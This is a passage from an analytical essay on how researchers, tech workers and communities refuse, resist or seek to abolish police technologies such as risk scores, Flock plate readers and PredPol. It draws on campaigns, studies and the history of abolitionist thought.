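Barabas describes two modes of refusal. In "refusal as resistance", researchers turn down work that would strengthen police, courts or prisons, and reject the assumptions behind it. (The name blurs McGranahan's distinction between refusal and resistance.) In "refusal as re-centering the margins", they hand over some money and control to the people a system affects, and support work those people lead. Barabas considers the first mode only a beginning, since a researcher can turn down a bad project and still expect to run the next one.

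She also warns researchers against three pitfalls. They may try to prove a harm that people already know about. They may adopt a "deficit narrative", which describes people by what they supposedly lack or threaten. Or they may make a harmful system more efficient and extend its reach, which abolitionists call a reformist reform.

Barabas nearly fell into the second pitfall herself. In 2016 she was on a team planning a platform that court administrators would use to audit pretrial risk scores for errors and bias. The team hoped that judges would then release more people. It asked community organisers to help design the platform, but they declined. They said the main problem with the scores was their exclusive focus on defendants, not their accuracy, because the courtroom itself had a punitive culture. They pointed out that the same court data could show how judges decide whom to release. The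 team dropped the audit platform and built a tool that estimated a given judge's risk of unlawfully detaining someone before trial.

The data suit this purpose better, because a detention order records what the judge did, while an arrest record is only an indirect sign of what a defendant did. But someone must still define which detentions are unlawful, and the new tool could give a misleading score to a judge with unusually difficult cases. Barabas shows that the organisers' refusal changed the research question, but she does not report that judges released more people as a result.

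In the second case, Barabas's team was negotiating for access to a state's court records when an official suggested that they evaluate electronic monitoring, in which people awaiting trial wear a tracking device. They had not planned such a study, but they considered it as a way to get the records. They first consulted James Kilgore, a researcher who campaigns against electronic monitoring. He directed them to a widely cited study that had used propensity score matching. In this method, analysts use recorded facts to estimate each person's chance of being put on a monitor, then compare monitored people with unmonitored people who had a similar chance. Kilgore objected that the study's 122 facts did not include employment, access to housing or the strictness of the supervising officer, which many analysts and former prisoners consider the most important influences on reoffending.

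In an invented example, 100 people are on monitors and 100 matched people are not. More of the monitored group have stable housing, perhaps because a court wants a fixed address before it approves a monitor. Police rearrest 10% of people with stable housing and 30% of people without it, and the monitors have no effect.

| | Monitored | Not monitored |
|---|---|---|
| People with stable housing | 80 | 60 |
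| People without it | 20 | 40 |
| Rearrests among those with stable housing | 8 | 6 |
| Rearrests among those without it | 6 | 12 |
| Total rearrests | 14 | 18 |

The monitored group has 22% fewer rearrests, and an analyst who cannot see the housing data may conclude that the monitors caused the difference. Adding more people to the study would not correct this error, because the two groups would still differ in housing. Even a correct estimate would omit other effects, such as a job lost because the wearer could not leave home in time for a shift. Barabas's team turned down the study, mainly because they thought the court's limited data would hide these harms and lead others to overlook the people who had described them.

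Her example of the third pitfall is Verus, software from LEO Technologies that transcribes prisoners' phone calls and searches them for keywords. During the Covid-19 pandemic the company promoted it as a way to protect the health of staff and prisoners. The company said it had searched for "coughing" and found a prisoner who claimed that inmates would cough on guards if the virus reached the jail. Covid infection and death rates in prisons were three to five times those of the general population. Making the transcripts more accurate would not have given anyone a test or a doctor. When critics complained, the chief executive replied that what prisons did with the information was "purely out of our control".

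Barabas's work with two Massachusetts groups illustrates the second, less dramatic mode of refusal. She and her colleagues proposed several studies to the Massachusetts Bail Fund, which pays bail for people who cannot afford it, and were met mostly with silence. Atara Rich-Shea, the fund's director, then told them that most researchers' questions harmed the people she served, and that the fund would not share its data unless it could hold the researchers accountable for how they used it. Barabas says the team's questions improved over the following conversations. She also helped CourtWatch MA, which sends volunteers to observe judges and prosecutors. The courts banned the public from bringing in phones and laptops, so the volunteers took notes by hand, and Barabas and others recruited students to type them up. This work was useful to the organisers but would earn little credit in computer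 science.

### The case against proving harm

Barabas's warning about proving harm is the hardest of her warnings to accept, because so much criticism of police technology consists of measuring its damage. Part of her argument is that when the officials who make decisions already know about a harm and tolerate it, another study gives them a reason to wait. After protests against police brutality, FBI director James Comey said in 2015 that the first step was to gather "more and better data" about the people police arrest. The historian Khalil Gibran Muhammad objected that this made the problem sound unproven. Barabas also quotes the artist Mimi Onuoha, who calls it a myth that the right evidence can overcome structural racism.

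In 2020, Harvard's Access to Justice Lab launched a randomised trial of whether having a lawyer at a first court appearance makes release from jail more likely. Jim Greiner, who ran the lab, said that "concrete evidence" could lead to better policy. Katy Naples-Mitchell, of another Harvard institute, replied that good evidence already existed and that the money should pay for lawyers instead. She added that governments demand much less proof before they expand policing or surveillance. Her case was particularly strong that year because Covid was spreading through the jails where people waited. In an ordinary year, a town with too few lawyers might reasonably assign them by lottery and learn from the results.

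Official data can also make a harmful policy look good. Barabas criticises a 2021 study that found children benefit from having a parent in prison. The study's main measure was whether the child was charged, convicted or imprisoned before the age of 25, so a child who was lonely, poor and out of school could still count as a success.

Evidence can still be useful. Onuoha's claim that it rarely brings change is a historical one, and Barabas supports it with examples rather than a count. Buolamwini and Gebru's audit got companies to improve their facial analysis software. The British geneticists were persuasive because they could explain why the nationality test would fail. Even Benjamin (2018), in *Ferguson is the Future*, qualifies the heading "The facts, alone, will not save us" with the word "alone".

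Refusal can also leave a harm unmeasured. If careful researchers decline to study electronic monitoring, the official who proposed the study can hire someone less careful, whose estimate may then be the only one legislators have. Researchers could reduce this risk by explaining publicly why the data would mislead, or by collecting better information themselves, as Kilgore does in Mapping E-carceration, which combines records of monitoring programmes with testimony from people who have worn the devices.

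Tuck and Yang warn specifically against studies that aim to convince people who are "completely closed to hearing" the result, or that merely legitimise what a community already knows. Their warning suggests that before collecting data, a researcher should be able to name someone who would act differently because of the answer. That could be a judge with a pending case about a faulty match, but probably not a police chief who has already signed the contract.

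### Researchers who refuse together

One researcher's refusal is easy to get around, so some researchers have organised. In 2020 Harrisburg University announced that its researchers had developed software to predict from a photograph of a face whether someone was likely to be a criminal. The university claimed that the software was 80% accurate and had no racial bias, and said that Springer Nature, a large academic publisher, would publish the work. Barabas and others formed the Coalition for Critical Technology and responded that June with an open letter, which more than 2,000 people eventually signed. They asked Springer Nature to withdraw its offer to publish, explain how it had reviewed the paper, condemn the use of criminal justice statistics to predict criminality, and acknowledge its part in encouraging such work. They also asked all publishers to reject similar studies.

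Their central objection was that no such software could work as advertised, because "criminal" is not a physical trait. A database of convicted people's faces reflects whom police arrest and courts convict. Springer Nature replied that it had never accepted the paper and that an editor had decided to reject it on 16 June, about a week before the letter appeared, so the coalition can't take credit for the rejection. The coalition also demanded a general ban, but journals still publish research on crime prediction. A complete ban would also do harm if editors applied it to papers that test such claims and find them false.

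Mathematicians had a more direct connection to police work, since PredPol had grown partly out of mathematical research at the University of California, Los Angeles. In June 2020 a group of them wrote to the *Notices of the American Mathematical Society*, urging colleagues to stop collaborating with police departments. More than 1,400 people signed the letter, which singled out predictive policing and called for public audits of any algorithm with a potentially high impact. The call for audits was in tension with the boycott, because an audit may help police fix and keep a tool that the boycott was meant to deprive of expertise. The boycott also lacked a way to check who complied, and most mathematicians had no police contract to give up. Its clearest effect was to make such work controversial within the profession.

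Students won a smaller but more definite victory in January 2021, when Harvard's engineering school cancelled a course on a policing strategy after they petitioned against it. Barabas says such petitions opposed courses that treated marginalised communities as laboratories.

In *The Institutional Capture of Abolitionist Dissent*, Mohapatra and Kuo extend refusal to research by many critics of the police. They want scholars to stop producing the growing body of work on predictive analytics, surveillance and body cameras that relies mainly on police data and perspectives, because they think it ends up presenting the police as the solution to police brutality.

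Mohapatra and Kuo's complaint is fair when a study accepts a police department's definition of crime and then helps it patrol more efficiently. It is less convincing as an objection to using police records, because the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition relies on them and outsiders often have no other way to learn what a department has bought. The complaint is stronger if it concerns who does the research and what they plan to do with the findings.

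### Engineers and their employers' contracts

Technology workers have more leverage than academics because a company cannot deliver a product without them. Their modern campaigns began in 2018 with opposition to Project Maven, Google's contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon. The table lists some of the largest or most consequential campaigns since then.

| Year and company | What workers demanded | Scale | Outcome |
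|---|---|---|---|
| 2018, Google | An end to Project Maven | About 4,000 signatures and a dozen resignations | Google let the contract expire in 2019 |
| 2018, Amazon | No sales of facial recognition to police | About 450 signatures | Amazon continued until its 2020 moratorium |
| 2019, Microsoft | An end to a $480 million army headset contract | More than 200 signatures | Microsoft kept the contract |
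| 2020, Google | No sales of technology to police | More than 1,600 signatures | Google made no such commitment |
| 2024, Google | An end to a cloud contract with the Israeli government | Sit-ins at two offices | Google kept the contract and fired about 50 people |
| 2025, Microsoft | An end to work for the Israeli military | Petitions, sit-ins and disruptions | Microsoft cut off some services to one military unit and fired several protesters |

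The number of signatures does not explain the results. More people signed the police petition at Google than the one at Amazon, and neither petition won its demand at the time. Amazon's moratorium came only during the George Floyd protests, so its employees were at most one influence among several. Microsoft acted in 2025 after *The Guardian* reported that an Israeli intelligence unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. The company's terms prohibited mass surveillance of civilians, so protesters could point to a specific breach.

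Immigration enforcement became a main target again in 2026, after federal agents shot and killed two people in Minneapolis in January. Hundreds of technology workers signed a letter asking their chief executives to cancel contracts with ICE, and more than 800 Google employees called on the company to disclose and end its work for immigration agencies. In February the French consultancy Capgemini said it would sell an American subsidiary that had a contract to help ICE locate people. French politicians and the company's unions had criticised the work. The sale would end Capgemini's involvement, but a new owner could continue the contract.

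The Pentagon likewise continued Project Maven with other suppliers, and Palantir became a major one. Google's workers kept their own labour out of the programme but did not stop the analysis of drone footage. The programme's survival matters less to someone whose main concern is complicity. An engineer may reasonably refuse to build a tool for deportation raids even if a colleague will build it next week, just as a doctor may refuse to assist at an execution. But if the aim is to protect the people targeted in the raids, a refusal has to delay the tool, raise its price or persuade others to refuse as well.

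Engineers are harder to replace when they have rare skills, when a deadline is close, or when their colleagues will also stop work. Unions and hardship funds can spread the burden of refusing, which would help the less privileged workers whom Barabas leaves out. Employers could also let staff decline police projects without penalty, a workplace version of the protected refusal that Benjamin wants for research subjects. But a company that can easily reassign the work might accept such a rule because it would change little.

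Engineers can sometimes make a difference even when a company can replace them in a day. In September 2019 Seth Vargo, a former employee of the software company Chef, learned that it had a contract with ICE. He took down code he had written and shared publicly, which some of Chef's customers relied on. Chef restored the code within hours, and its chief executive initially defended the contract. A few days later, after employees and members of the public complained, he announced that Chef would not renew its contracts with ICE and the border agency when they expired over the following year. Chef would complete the work until then, and both agencies could look for another supplier in the meantime.

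## Resistance and self-defence against systems in use

Chef kept working for ICE until its contracts ran out. Most refusals are limited in a similar way, because declining to build the next system does little about the cameras, scores and databases that police already have. Some of the people those systems affect evade them, some find out how they work, and others try to make them harder to run. Many writers call this resistance, but they disagree on what the word covers.

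### What counts as resistance

Ganesh and Moss (2022), in *Resistance and refusal to algorithmic harms*, use "resistance" partly to describe how companies respond to complaints. In what they call the dominant mode of resistance, complaints about a harm "filter up" to a large technology company, which turns them into a design fix. Refusal, by contrast, questions whether the technology deserves its place in people's lives. Wright's (2022) summary of the paper gives the example of Kronos, software that Starbucks used to schedule shifts. It gave a single mother an 8 a.m. start, so she had to get up at 5 a.m. for a three-hour journey to childcare and then to work. A programmer could change the schedule, but that wouldn't provide affordable housing near the childcare centre.

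Most activists use "resistance" to mean opposition by people with no say over the system. *Resistance in the data-driven society* similarly defines it as intentional action in opposition to someone or something. Agnew, McKee and colleagues (2023), all at Google DeepMind, argue in *Technologies of Resistance to AI* that AI should be "resistible". Their broader definition of resistance includes adapting a tool to local needs while still benefiting from it. This definition suits a chatbot better than a police camera, because the people being filmed can adapt little about the camera.

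This section uses "resistance" as activists do. Resistance may lead a company to fix its design, but that is only one possible result. Self-defence overlaps with resistance, but a community can also defend itself without confronting anyone, for example by teaching its members who holds their data.

### The range of responses

The fullest list of such acts is in DeVrio, Eslami and Holstein's *Building, Shifting, & Employing Power* (2024). They collected 96 documented cases in which people without control over an algorithm tried to remedy a harm they believed it caused. They started with ten cases from earlier research, followed citations, and searched academic papers, news and social media. Most early results came from wealthier countries, so they ran extra searches for other regions. They stopped when new cases no longer added new types of response.

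The 96 cases contained 169 responses, classified into nine types. People in these cases used three strategies: they protected themselves or others, put pressure on whoever ran the system, or strengthened their ability to do either later.

| Type of response | Strategy | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Working around a harm | Protect | Delivery riders in China ignore the app's route and take a shortcut |
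| Using the law | Pressure | More than 600,000 Californians sign a petition for a privacy measure |
| Investigating | Strengthen | A Rotterdam resident requests the data behind a welfare fraud score |
| Impairing the system | Protect, pressure | Amazon drivers put stickers over the cameras that monitor them |
| Depriving it of data | Protect, pressure | Facebook users log out for a week |
| Confusing it | Protect, pressure | A browser extension clicks on adverts to mislead trackers |
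| Complaining to those with power | Protect, pressure | A worker in Spain reports secret facial recognition to a regulator |
| Publicising the harm | Pressure, strengthen | Students protest against exam grades set by an algorithm |
| Organising with others affected | Protect, strengthen | San Diego residents form a coalition against "smart" streetlights |

Protective responses often bring the fastest relief, but they usually have to work within the system's rules. Some Booking.com users, for example, entered lower scores to correct hotel ratings they thought were too high, but they could not push a bad hotel below 2.5, the site's lowest possible rating. Pressure can achieve more, as when officials replaced the algorithm's grades with teachers' grades after the exam protests.

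DeVrio and colleagues did not rate how well the responses worked, so their list can't be used to compare the effectiveness of lawsuits and stickers, for example. The list also leaves out undocumented acts. Evasion is probably more common than the cases suggest, because a driver who has found a way past a camera has good reason to keep quiet about it. DeVrio and colleagues class covering a camera as a form of refusal, but under the categories used here it fits better as resistance because it obstructs a system that is already running.

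*(Re)assembling algorithmic resistance* (Zenkl, 2026) reviews 106 publications and groups researchers' ideas of resistance, rather than people's acts, into seven clusters, including "Algorithm Aversion" and "Mundane Opposition". It compares the clusters on six properties, such as intention, scale and visibility. Zenkl argues that a study's theories, methods and institutional setting shape what researchers recognise as resistance. Intention is the most useful of the six properties for analysing resistance to police technology, because a detective who ignores a face match out of a general distrust of computers may spare someone a wrongful arrest without opposing surveillance.

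### Disguise, false data and sabotage

Obfuscation means adding ambiguous or misleading information to interfere with data collection. Disguise hides or alters the signal that a system looks for. The research tool Fawkes makes tiny changes to the pixels in a person's photographs before they go online. The changes are invisible to people but are meant to stop facial recognition software from learning what the person looks like.

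Fawkes could frustrate a company that collects photographs from the web, but it would not affect a picture that police took after an arrest. The protection may also stop working, because the company can keep improving its software while photographs already online stay the same. DeVrio and colleagues add that it does no harm if Fawkes causes the software to mistake one person for another, since its users want to avoid recognition anyway. That is less reassuring when police use the software, because they have jailed people over false matches.

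Drivers have similar trouble hiding from licence plate readers. Flock's cameras also record dents, bumper stickers and roof racks, according to SlashGear's *How Many Flock Cameras Are In The US?* (2026), and officers can search for a "red pickup truck with a dog in the bed". Software like the Border Patrol's, which looks for suspicious driving patterns, might even flag a detour.

The general objection to evasion is that it protects one person at a time and shows the vendor what to fix. But even brief protection may be enough for someone to get to a clinic or an immigration hearing. People can also evade a system together. Uber and Lyft drivers once turned off their apps at the same time to fake a shortage, which raised fares. The tactic worked because the companies needed drivers, whereas police cameras can record people without their cooperation.

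Agnew and colleagues suggest judging a tool of resistance by whether it works without the consent of those in power, whether ordinary people can use it, whether it acts in time, and whether it is safe. Disguise clearly works without that consent, but ordinary people often can't use it because many of the tools require technical knowledge. It may also be unsafe, since a tool can stop working without the user noticing.

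Sabotage is more direct. Pedestrians in Arizona slashed the tyres of self-driving cars that a company was testing on their streets, and SlashGear mentions vandalism of licence plate readers. People who break cameras risk prosecution, and a replacement for a Flock camera can go up quickly because it runs on solar power and a mobile connection.

### The Luddites

People who attack machines risk comparison with the Luddites, the English textile workers whose name became an insult for anyone afraid of new technology. In *Towards Algorithmic Luddism*, Charitsis, Laamanen and Lehtiniemi (2024) want to reclaim the name. Luddites began breaking knitting machines around Nottingham in March 1811 and destroyed about a thousand within a year. They were skilled machine operators themselves, and they objected to employers using the new machines to cut wages and replace skilled workers. The historian Eric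 Hobsbawm called their method "collective bargaining by riot". The government sent in soldiers and spies and made machine-breaking punishable by death. The movement collapsed, but it inspired later trade unions.

In this reading, a modern Luddite asks who benefits from a technology and who is harmed by it. Monash Lens' *I'm a Luddite. You should be one, too* applies this question to employers who monitor their staff and to apps that manage gig workers. Charitsis and colleagues extend it beyond the workplace to anyone an algorithm sorts or scores. They propose an "Algorithmic Luddism" that combines refusal and resistance with new ideas about what algorithms should be for.

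Many who dismiss the Luddites just use their name as an insult. In the late 1990s Microsoft's lawyer John Warden described the US government's antitrust case against the company as "a return of the Luddites", though the case was about competition. A better criticism is that a machine can hurt one trade and help everyone else, in this case by making cloth cheaper. Charitsis and colleagues concentrate on the workers and say little about people who needed cheaper clothes.

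The comparison with the Luddites also fits some opponents of police technology better than others. Ganesh and Moss associate "New-Luddism" with refusal, but workers who broke machines to win better conditions were bargaining. If they would have accepted the machines on fair terms, their closest successors are the groups that want strict rules for licence plate readers, rather than abolitionists, who would reject the cameras on any terms.

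### Public records

Public records laws let people request documents from government agencies. The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition keeps what it learns from these requests in a database called Architecture of Surveillance. In 2022, the coalition and Law for Black Lives published a guide to using these laws in abolitionist organising.

Watch the Watchers is the best-known product of these requests. It grew out of copwatch, the practice of observing and documenting police as they make arrests. According to the coalition's description on Community Resource Hub, its members adapted copwatch to surveillance about a decade ago and exposed undercover police at a May Day event in 2015. In March 2023 they launched a website where anyone can look up a Los Angeles officer's photograph, rank and serial number by name.

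The photographs came from Ben Camacho, a local journalist who had asked the police for them in October 2021. The Intercept (2023) reports that the department first claimed to have no digital portraits, although it regularly posted them on social media. Camacho sued, and the city handed over 9,310 photographs in a settlement. The city said it had left out officers who worked undercover, and its lawyer put their number at fewer than 100.

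After the site launched, 321 officers said they did undercover work and the site had exposed them. The president of the police commission warned that cartels and other criminals could use it to find officers and their families. The city sued Camacho and the coalition to get the photographs back, but the next day another group published them on its own website and through a file-sharing network. Hamid Khan replied that the coalition had not published home addresses. The police union also defined "undercover" very broadly, to include anyone who had ever done such work.

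The coalition could reasonably rely on the city's assurance, but if the city included an undercover officer by mistake, nobody can now withdraw the picture, and publishing thousands of photographs at once makes such a mistake more likely to matter. The site's benefits are also limited. It can help a resident name an officer in a complaint, but the coalition itself argues that complaint bodies routinely fail to control misconduct.

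Records requests can also reveal how police use a system. Plate reader systems keep audit logs of officers' searches, and the website HaveIBeenFlocked publishes logs that police departments have released. In *Sunlight for the Surveillers*, van Pelt writes that readers of the logs spotted a pattern suggesting that an officer in Joplin, Missouri, was using the system to stalk someone. The department, which had missed the pattern for fourteen months, investigated and then announced that the officer no longer worked there.

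The logs expose other people too. 404 Media's *Police Unmask Millions of Surveillance Targets Because of Flock Redaction Error* reports that some departments released them without removing licence plates, which revealed millions of searches and many active investigations. Van Pelt argues that the public needs the plates to detect abuse. But a plate in the log could belong to a witness or a stalking victim. HaveIBeenFlocked's *Responsible Transparency* says that the site tries to remove the birth dates, addresses and social security numbers that officers type into the "search reason" field, but that its process is imperfect.

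Flock responded by threatening the site and restricting the logs. From 11 December 2025, network audit logs no longer included officers' names or licence plates, according to a police reply quoted in HaveIBeenFlocked's *Flock Decides Cops Can't Be Trusted with Cop Data*. The change protects drivers' privacy but makes a case like Joplin's much harder for the public to find.

### Maps of the cameras

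Activists can map cameras without help from the police. In 2024 the software engineer Will Freeman kept noticing black cameras beside the road as he drove across the United States. He found more in his home town of Huntsville, Alabama, and none of his friends knew what they were. He built DeFlock, a website where volunteers record the locations of licence plate readers. 404 Media's *The Open Source Project DeFlock Is Mapping License Plate Surveillance Cameras* explains that DeFlock uses OpenStreetMap, a free map that the public can edit.

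SlashGear reports that by 20 August 2026 DeFlock had mapped 133,607 cameras, about 110,000 of them made by Flock. The Washington Examiner's *DeFlock started from one man's curiosity* (2026) reports more than 120,000 active Flock cameras. If both figures are right, volunteers may have mapped around nine in ten active Flock cameras, though the map could include cameras that cities have since removed. DeFlock's core team has only five to ten people.

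A map shows drivers which roads have cameras and gives residents something specific to raise with their council. It can't show who searches the records, and it misses plate readers on patrol cars. A map of fixed cameras would also be little help against cameras in ride-hailing and delivery vehicles. SlashGear cites a report that Flock had pitched a plan to put cameras in 350,000 of these vehicles.

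### Depending on data

DeFlock's map is an example of counter-data, which activists collect to challenge official accounts or record what officials leave out. Another is the Institute for Justice's *The IJ Database of ALPR Abuse* (2026), a catalogue of more than 100 incidents involving plate readers, including stalking and wrongful stops.

Andrus, Ghoshal and Dasgupta (2025), in *From Data Activism to Activism in a Time of Data-Centrism*, worry that this work can make movements depend on the kind of evidence they distrust. In 2022 Seattle's mayor proposed paying for ShotSpotter, and Andrus attended a community panel against it. After the speakers discussed why the city should not trust such data-driven systems, one of them defended an alternative plan by saying, "I have the proof right here, the data doesn't lie." Sarah T. Hamid of the Carceral Tech Resistance Network noticed a similar habit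 in her own group, whose members spent a week obsessed with filling the blank cells in a spreadsheet before they asked themselves why.

Activists can also end up using the same technology as the police. TRT World's *Face to badge* describes a website that uses facial recognition to identify Los Angeles officers. The site may help someone who has an officer's photograph but not their name, though it also makes it harder to argue that nobody should identify strangers by their faces.

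Andrus and colleagues describe a group in Seattle that challenged the city's statistical view of homelessness by sharing accounts from the street, without producing rival statistics. They call this "generative epistemological refusal", which means rejecting the assumption that only data count as knowledge and offering another way to understand the problem. They do not, however, want activists to give up data.

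I think the danger depends on what a campaign uses its numbers to argue. Residents can use a count of cameras without believing that data capture everything. A campaign that opposes ShotSpotter mainly because of its errors is in a weaker position, since a more accurate detector would resolve its main objection.

### Community data defence

The Our Data Bodies project started with what people already knew about being watched. *Our Data Our Bodies* (Petty, Lewis and colleagues, 2018) reports on nearly 135 long interviews in marginalised neighbourhoods of the project's three cities. The project turned what it learned into the *Digital Defense Playbook* (Gangadharan, Petty and colleagues, 2018), a workbook of group activities, tip sheets and residents' stories.

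According to Allied Media Projects, the *Playbook* helps groups talk about data collection in ways that ease the strain of being profiled by police, welfare offices and hospitals. Software is not its main subject. It draws on "Power Not Paranoia", a framework that grew out of conversations between the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition and residents of Skid Row. It is also meant to explain "the differences between being safe and being secure". Tenants might use that distinction to ask whether the cameras in their lobby protect them or only record them.

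The Forge, a publication for organisers, presents data defence as a strategy based on rights, including the right to see all government data and the right to leave a data system. It calls such rights inherent and urges people to exercise them to find their limits. People may find those limits quickly with police, because a department can refuse to delete a record whatever rights its subject claims.

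This kind of defence is fairly safe and needs no technical skill. It can also prepare people for a campaign, so it is a good example of what DeVrio and colleagues call strengthening. But a workshop cannot remove anyone from a police database, and gains in trust or confidence are hard to measure.

### When exposure leads to a patch

Flock announced several changes in August 2026 after a series of reports about officers misusing its cameras. Fortune's *Flock Safety says it will totally be better* (2026) describes an audit tool, compulsory for police customers, that locks out users whose searches look abnormal. Officers must also enter a code that ties each search to a case. Flock is cutting its standard storage period from 30 days to seven, with longer storage for evidence. These changes resemble the process that Ganesh and Moss describe, in which a company turns complaints into design fixes.

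Freeman called many of the changes "symbolic". He told the Washington Examiner that the seven-day period is only a recommended default for new customers, and that officers accused of misuse had entered case numbers that looked legitimate. The ACLU's *Despite New Updates, Flock's Creepy Cameras Remain Major Civil Liberties Threat* adds that nobody has independently evaluated the audit tool.

The shorter storage period could help where a department adopts it. Suppose a town's cameras record 10,000 vehicles a day. After 30 days the database holds 300,000 records, but with a seven-day limit it never holds more than 70,000. An officer who wants to trace a former partner then has much less to search. However, the cameras still record just as many vehicles and alert police to any plate on a watch list.

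The evidence that activists collect may encourage this sort of patch. An audit log can reveal a stalker because the searches form an odd pattern, but it can't show that an ordinary search is wrong. A campaign that relies on logs will therefore tend to win protections against misuse, and people who object to recording every driver need a different argument.

Exposure can also lead a town to drop a system instead of accepting the vendor's fix. By February 2026, six months before Flock announced its changes, at least 30 localities had switched off their Flock cameras or cancelled their contracts, according to Michigan Public (2026).

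## Abolition of police technology and of the policing it serves

A town that cancels its contract for Flock cameras still has a police department, which can buy cameras from another company. Abolitionists therefore want to end policing itself as well as the technology it uses. Their ideas long predate the software and began in an argument about what should have followed slavery.

### From slavery to software

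In *Black Reconstruction* (1935), the sociologist and historian W. E. B. Du Bois argued that the legal end of slavery was not enough, because freed people also needed land, schools and the vote. He called the effort to secure them "abolition democracy". *Revolution of Thought and Action* (Obst, 2022) traces the term both as the name of a political movement and as a democratic ideal. The activist and philosopher Angela Davis later applied it to prisons, arguing that they had taken over some of slavery's functions because the country never built the institutions freed people needed. Abolition in this sense includes building such institutions as well as what Davis, quoted in Inquest, calls a "negative process of tearing down".

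Lester (2021) argues in *Whose democracy in which state?* that today's abolitionists concentrate on ending the carceral state and building alternatives to it, and neglect Du Bois's interest in challenging and using state power. After the Civil War, federal troops protected Black voters from white violence. Anyone who takes Du Bois as a guide has to decide who would provide that protection without police.

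The geographer Ruth Wilson Gilmore studied California's prison-building boom in *Golden Gulag* (2007). In *Towards an Abolitionist AI*, Earl (2021) quotes her later remark that "freedom is a place", meaning that people have to make actual places where they can live freely. Gilmore and Angela Davis helped found the group Critical Resistance in the late 1990s. As Astraea Foundation's *Movement Strategy, Response & Resistance* explains, the group wants to end the "prison industrial complex", the shared interest of government and industry in using surveillance, policing and imprisonment to deal with social problems. In June 2020, the organiser Mariame Kaba brought the case against police to a much larger audience with a *New York Times* essay, in which she proposed halving police numbers and budgets immediately and eventually making police obsolete.

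Simone Browne connected this history to surveillance in *Dark Matters* (2015). One of her examples is an eighteenth-century New York law that required enslaved people to carry a lit lantern if they went out after dark without a white person. The lantern was a simple technology that let any white resident pick out and question the person carrying it. Ruha Benjamin's *Race After Technology* (2019) updated the argument with the "New Jim Code", her name for technologies that reproduce racial inequality while their makers promote them as more objective than the people they replace.

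Sarah T. Hamid of the Carceral Tech Resistance Network developed the idea of carceral technology in a 2020 interview with the magazine *Logic*. She used the term for tools involved in controlling, capturing and exiling whole categories of people. Like "carceral AI", the term groups tools by what they do to people, but it extends beyond software to a lantern or a paper file of suspected gang members. It also makes abolitionists wary of substitutes for jail, such as ankle monitors. A technologist who wore one for a year told the Astraea Foundation that it was "another form of incarceration", though a court may see it as a humane alternative. Many prisoners would still choose the monitor over a cell, and the theory needs to allow for that difference in degree.

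Data for Black Lives, a network of activists and scientists, used "abolition" less literally. In 2019 its founder, Yeshimabeit Milner, called for people to "abolish Big Data", by which she meant keeping the data but taking control of it away from a few powerful institutions and giving it to the communities that need it.

### Four different aims

People who say they want to abolish police algorithms may have any of four aims in mind.

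| What would end | What could remain |
|---|---|
| One tool, such as a gunshot detector | All the other tools, and the police |
| All police technology | Officers with notebooks, tip-offs and their own judgement |
| Policing | Other public services, which might use computers |
| AI as a means of governing people | Other kinds of computing, and possibly the police |

Most campaigns are about one tool, even when the campaigners want much more. In *Up Against the Firewall*, Ruizesparza and Martinez (2024) describe how Lucy Parsons Labs, a research collective in Chicago, helped organise against ShotSpotter. The coalition formed in 2021 after a police officer responding to a ShotSpotter alert killed Adam Toledo, who was 13. Toledo had dropped a gun and raised his empty hands. Ruizesparza and Martinez call Chicago's decision to end the contract a major victory, but say the decision leaves mass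 surveillance in place and that even preventing a technology's use is "insufficient" if the society around it stays the same.

Few activists want to end all police technology and leave the police otherwise alone. Rahman (2022) explains in *Police Technology and the Danger of Reform* that police adopted data partly in answer to complaints about racist officers, so taking it away would leave officers to act on their own prejudices. Alexis Takahashi, an organiser interviewed by Oulmane in *Exposing Algorithmic Ecologies*, reaches the same conclusion by starting from the tools: "As long as policing exists, that technology can be used in carceral ways."

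Rahman's dilemma does not cover every position. A prejudiced officer with a notebook can stop only the people he meets, but with a plate-reader database he can look up where thousands of people drove last week. Removing the database would not make him fairer, but it would reduce how many people he could affect. Someone could reasonably want the database removed and still want a police force.

People also disagree about what it means to abolish policing. Defector's *Abolition Requires Struggle* criticises the legal scholar Tracey Meares for wanting to abolish policing "as we know it" and turn it into a service everyone can enjoy. Kaba uses the word to mean eventually getting rid of the police. In practice, abolitionists often start by reducing the work police do. In Atlanta, the Black trans-led group SNaPCo noticed that cameras on police vehicles were leading to more arrests of Black residents.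 According to the Astraea Foundation, the group worked with the city to send people to support services before an arrest. The foundation reports that this scheme, which left the cameras unchanged, prevented 130 arrests between 2017 and 2019.

"AI abolition" is the broadest and vaguest of the four aims. It covers systems that police never use, such as those that sort welfare claimants, but does not necessarily include abolishing the police. Conversely, one legal proposal described below would use algorithms to eliminate much of the police.

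### Mapping the ecology of PredPol

The Algorithmic Ecology is the movement's best-known method for analysing an algorithm. The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition published it in March 2020 with Free Radicals, a group started by science students disillusioned with their field's politics. The method grew out of their campaign against PredPol. In Just Tech's *Automating Banishment* (2021), the coalition describes it as a map of the "entire ecosystem that surrounds police algorithms". Its four layers cover the community an algorithm affects, its daily operation, the institutions behind it and the ideology that justifies it. The coalition's records and other investigations are detailed enough to apply all four layers to PredPol.

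The community layer concerns the people who live inside PredPol's boxes. The Markup's *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* (2021), an investigation with Gizmodo, drew on a large set of unsecured data and found that the neighbourhoods with the fewest predictions tended to be whiter and richer. Many of them went years without one. The neighbourhoods PredPol targeted had more Black and Latino residents and more families poor enough to qualify for free or reduced-price school lunches. A forecast may also affect how officers behave once they arrive. In Khan and Ugarte's *Police Surveillance in Los Angeles* (2023), Hamid Khan describes a police killing at a shopping mall inside a zone marked by LASER, the city's other forecasting programme. He argues that the officers had been primed to expect a serious threat.

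In operation, PredPol's map depends on the data and the people who handle it. Los Angeles police sent the company an automated feed every two hours, according to Architecture of Surveillance's *Predpol*. The feed included unsubstantiated calls to police, so a neighbour's unfounded complaint could help put a box on the map.

The map differs most from a technical review in its institutional layer. The anthropologist Jeffrey Brantingham led the academics who developed PredPol, and his university, UCLA, became the company's "lead investor". The coalition also obtained the Los Angeles police's application to the Justice Department for predictive policing funds. *Automating Banishment* (2022), an excerpt from the coalition's report published in Black Agenda Report, adds property developers, advocacy groups and the US military to the institutions that the coalition says inform police violence in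 the city.

The last layer is ideology, the beliefs that make a forecast seem like a sensible response to crime. One is that a computer cannot be racist. Another is the "broken windows" theory that cracking down on minor disorder prevents serious crime. *This Is a Story About Nerds and Cops* (Wang, 2017) begins with a 2011 paper from Harvard and the National Institute of Justice that called for a "radical reformation of the role of science in policing". People who share that hope may treat a police forecast as a scientific finding, although it is also a decision about whom to watch.

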